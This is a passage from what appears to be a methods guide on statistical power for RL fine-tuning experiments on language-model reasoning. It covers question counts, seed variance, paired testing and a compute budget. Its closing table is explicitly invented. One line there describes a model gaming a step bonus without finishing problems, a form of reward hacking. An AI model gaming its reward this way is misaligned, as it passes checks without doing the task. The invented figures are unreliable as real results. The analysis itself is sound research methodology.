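At D = 0.20, about 1,740 questions are enough. If the two arms' successes were unrelated, D would be about 0.49 and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed. In one comparison on 500 episodes, Chen and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the episodes where the two models disagree, and got p = 0.0113 for a difference of 3.2 points. That implies the models disagreed on only about 35 to 40 episodes. The result is much stronger than an unpaired test would suggest, but it covers only one training run of each model.

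Sampling adds noise even when the model and the questions stay fixed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small benchmarks varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. Sampling several attempts per question reduces this noise. If the problems are generated, adding more questions is just as easy and also reduces the noise from the choice of questions.

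### How many training runs

More test questions can only make the score of one trained model more precise. A second run with a different random seed samples different rollouts, learns from them and produces a different model.

When a score averages several large tests, the standard deviation between seeds of the same method is often below one point. It was 0.4 to 0.6 points in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), on mathematics with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 0.8 points in *SD-Search* (2026), on question answering with 3 billion. On programming, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 at 32 billion. Scores on narrower tests vary more. In *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains on Sudoku, the standard deviation for a single difficulty level was at most 4 points.

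Small differences can change sign between seeds. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on AIME problems, and the difference in single-attempt accuracy was −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points on three seeds. The +1.0 came from the main experiment. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that results varied more across three fine-tuning runs of the same recipe than they did with any change to the data or recipe it tested. It recommends measuring this variation before running any ablations. The team can do this by training the outcome-only arm just three times and looking at the spread.

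The number of runs needed depends on how much the difference between two arms varies across repeated runs. Using the same seed for both arms removes some of the noise because they get the problems in the same order, but their models soon diverge. In two sets of 24 such pairs, Singh and colleagues found that the difference had standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.9 points. The table gives the resulting 95% interval for the average difference.

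| Paired seeds | Spread of 1.6 points | Spread of 2.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±4.0 | ±7.2 |
| 5 | ±2.0 | ±3.6 |
| 10 | ±1.1 | ±2.1 |

A team needs about five paired seeds at the smaller spread and ten at the larger to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Three seeds, the usual number in published work, are too few at either spread. Even six seeds can give a misleading result, as when Singh and colleagues saw a gain over six seeds on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that did not appear on 18 new seeds.

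The number of questions and the number of seeds each limit the precision of the result, so an analysis should resample both. When Singh and colleagues did this for a 0.8-point gain measured on 200 problems, the interval included zero each time, even though the gain was consistent across dozens of seeds. On 1,543 further problems, the interval ran from 0.4 to 1.2 points.

The full design takes little compute for small models. The outcome-only arm needs one version and the other six arms need two each, so ten seeds make 130 runs. Singh and colleagues' 1,668 runs, on models of up to 4 billion parameters, took 1,468 GPU-hours, or about 0.9 GPU-hours each. At that rate, 130 runs would take about 115 GPU-hours, plus the trials for tuning. The team can run every arm in the first row of the predictions table, where the gate should help, and only the outcome-only, tuned, gated and random arms in the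 other rows, because repeating every arm there would waste compute.

### Reading an invented result

**The percentages in this table are invented.** They illustrate what a run of the first row of the predictions might produce with ten seeds and 2,000 test questions. Every column uses whole-response credit except the last, which repeats the "both right" measure with the bonus on the step's own tokens.

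| Arm | Answer right | Step right | Both right | Step right in wrong answers | Groups with no signal | Both right, step-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 40 | 60 | 33 | 45 | 30 | – |
| Equal-weight sum | 38 | 76 | 34 | 68 | 14 | 40 |
| Tuned sum (λ = 0.1) | 42 | 68 | 37 | 53 | 14 | 42 |
| Gated | 43 | 66 | 41 | 44 | 27 | 43 |
| Gated, rescaled | 43 | 67 | 41 | 46 | 27 | 43 |
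| Random gate | 40 | 66 | 35 | 52 | 27 | 38 |
| Reversed gate | 37 | 72 | 31 | 65 | 17 | 37 |

Suppose the difference between any two arms has a 95% interval of ±1.5 points. A paper that compared only the equal-weight sum and the gate would report that gating raised answer accuracy by 5 points. The tuned sum gains 4 of those points without a gate, and the remaining 1-point difference is within the interval. So the experiment gives no good evidence that the condition improved accuracy.

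For sound answers, by contrast, the condition caused the improvement that the team predicted. The share with both right is 4 points higher with the gate than with the tuned sum and 6 points higher than with the random gate, and enlarging the bonus makes no difference. Lucky answers, the gap between "answer right" and "both right", fall from 7% of responses under the outcome reward to 5% with the tuned sum and 2% with the gate.

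The factorial arms help to explain the equal-weight sum's poor accuracy. Compared with the outcome reward, a bonus for steps in right answers raises accuracy by 3 points, and a bonus for steps in wrong answers lowers it by 3. If these effects were additive, the equal-weight sum would score 40%. It scores 38%, but that gap is estimated from four arms and has an interval of about ±2.1 points, so it may be chance. The share of wrong answers with a correct step rises from 45% to 68% under the equal-weight sum, because the model has learned to collect the step bonus without finishing the problem.

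When the bonus applies only to the step's own tokens, the gate's lead over the tuned sum shrinks from 4 points to 1. This 3-point change is larger than its interval of about ±2.1, so where the bonus is applied probably matters. A plausible reason is that whole-response credit also reinforces the bad subtraction in a late slip, while step-level credit reinforces only the correct multiplication. On these invented numbers, a team that can credit steps separately could use the tuned sum without the gate, while a team limited to one score per response would have a reason to keep the gate.
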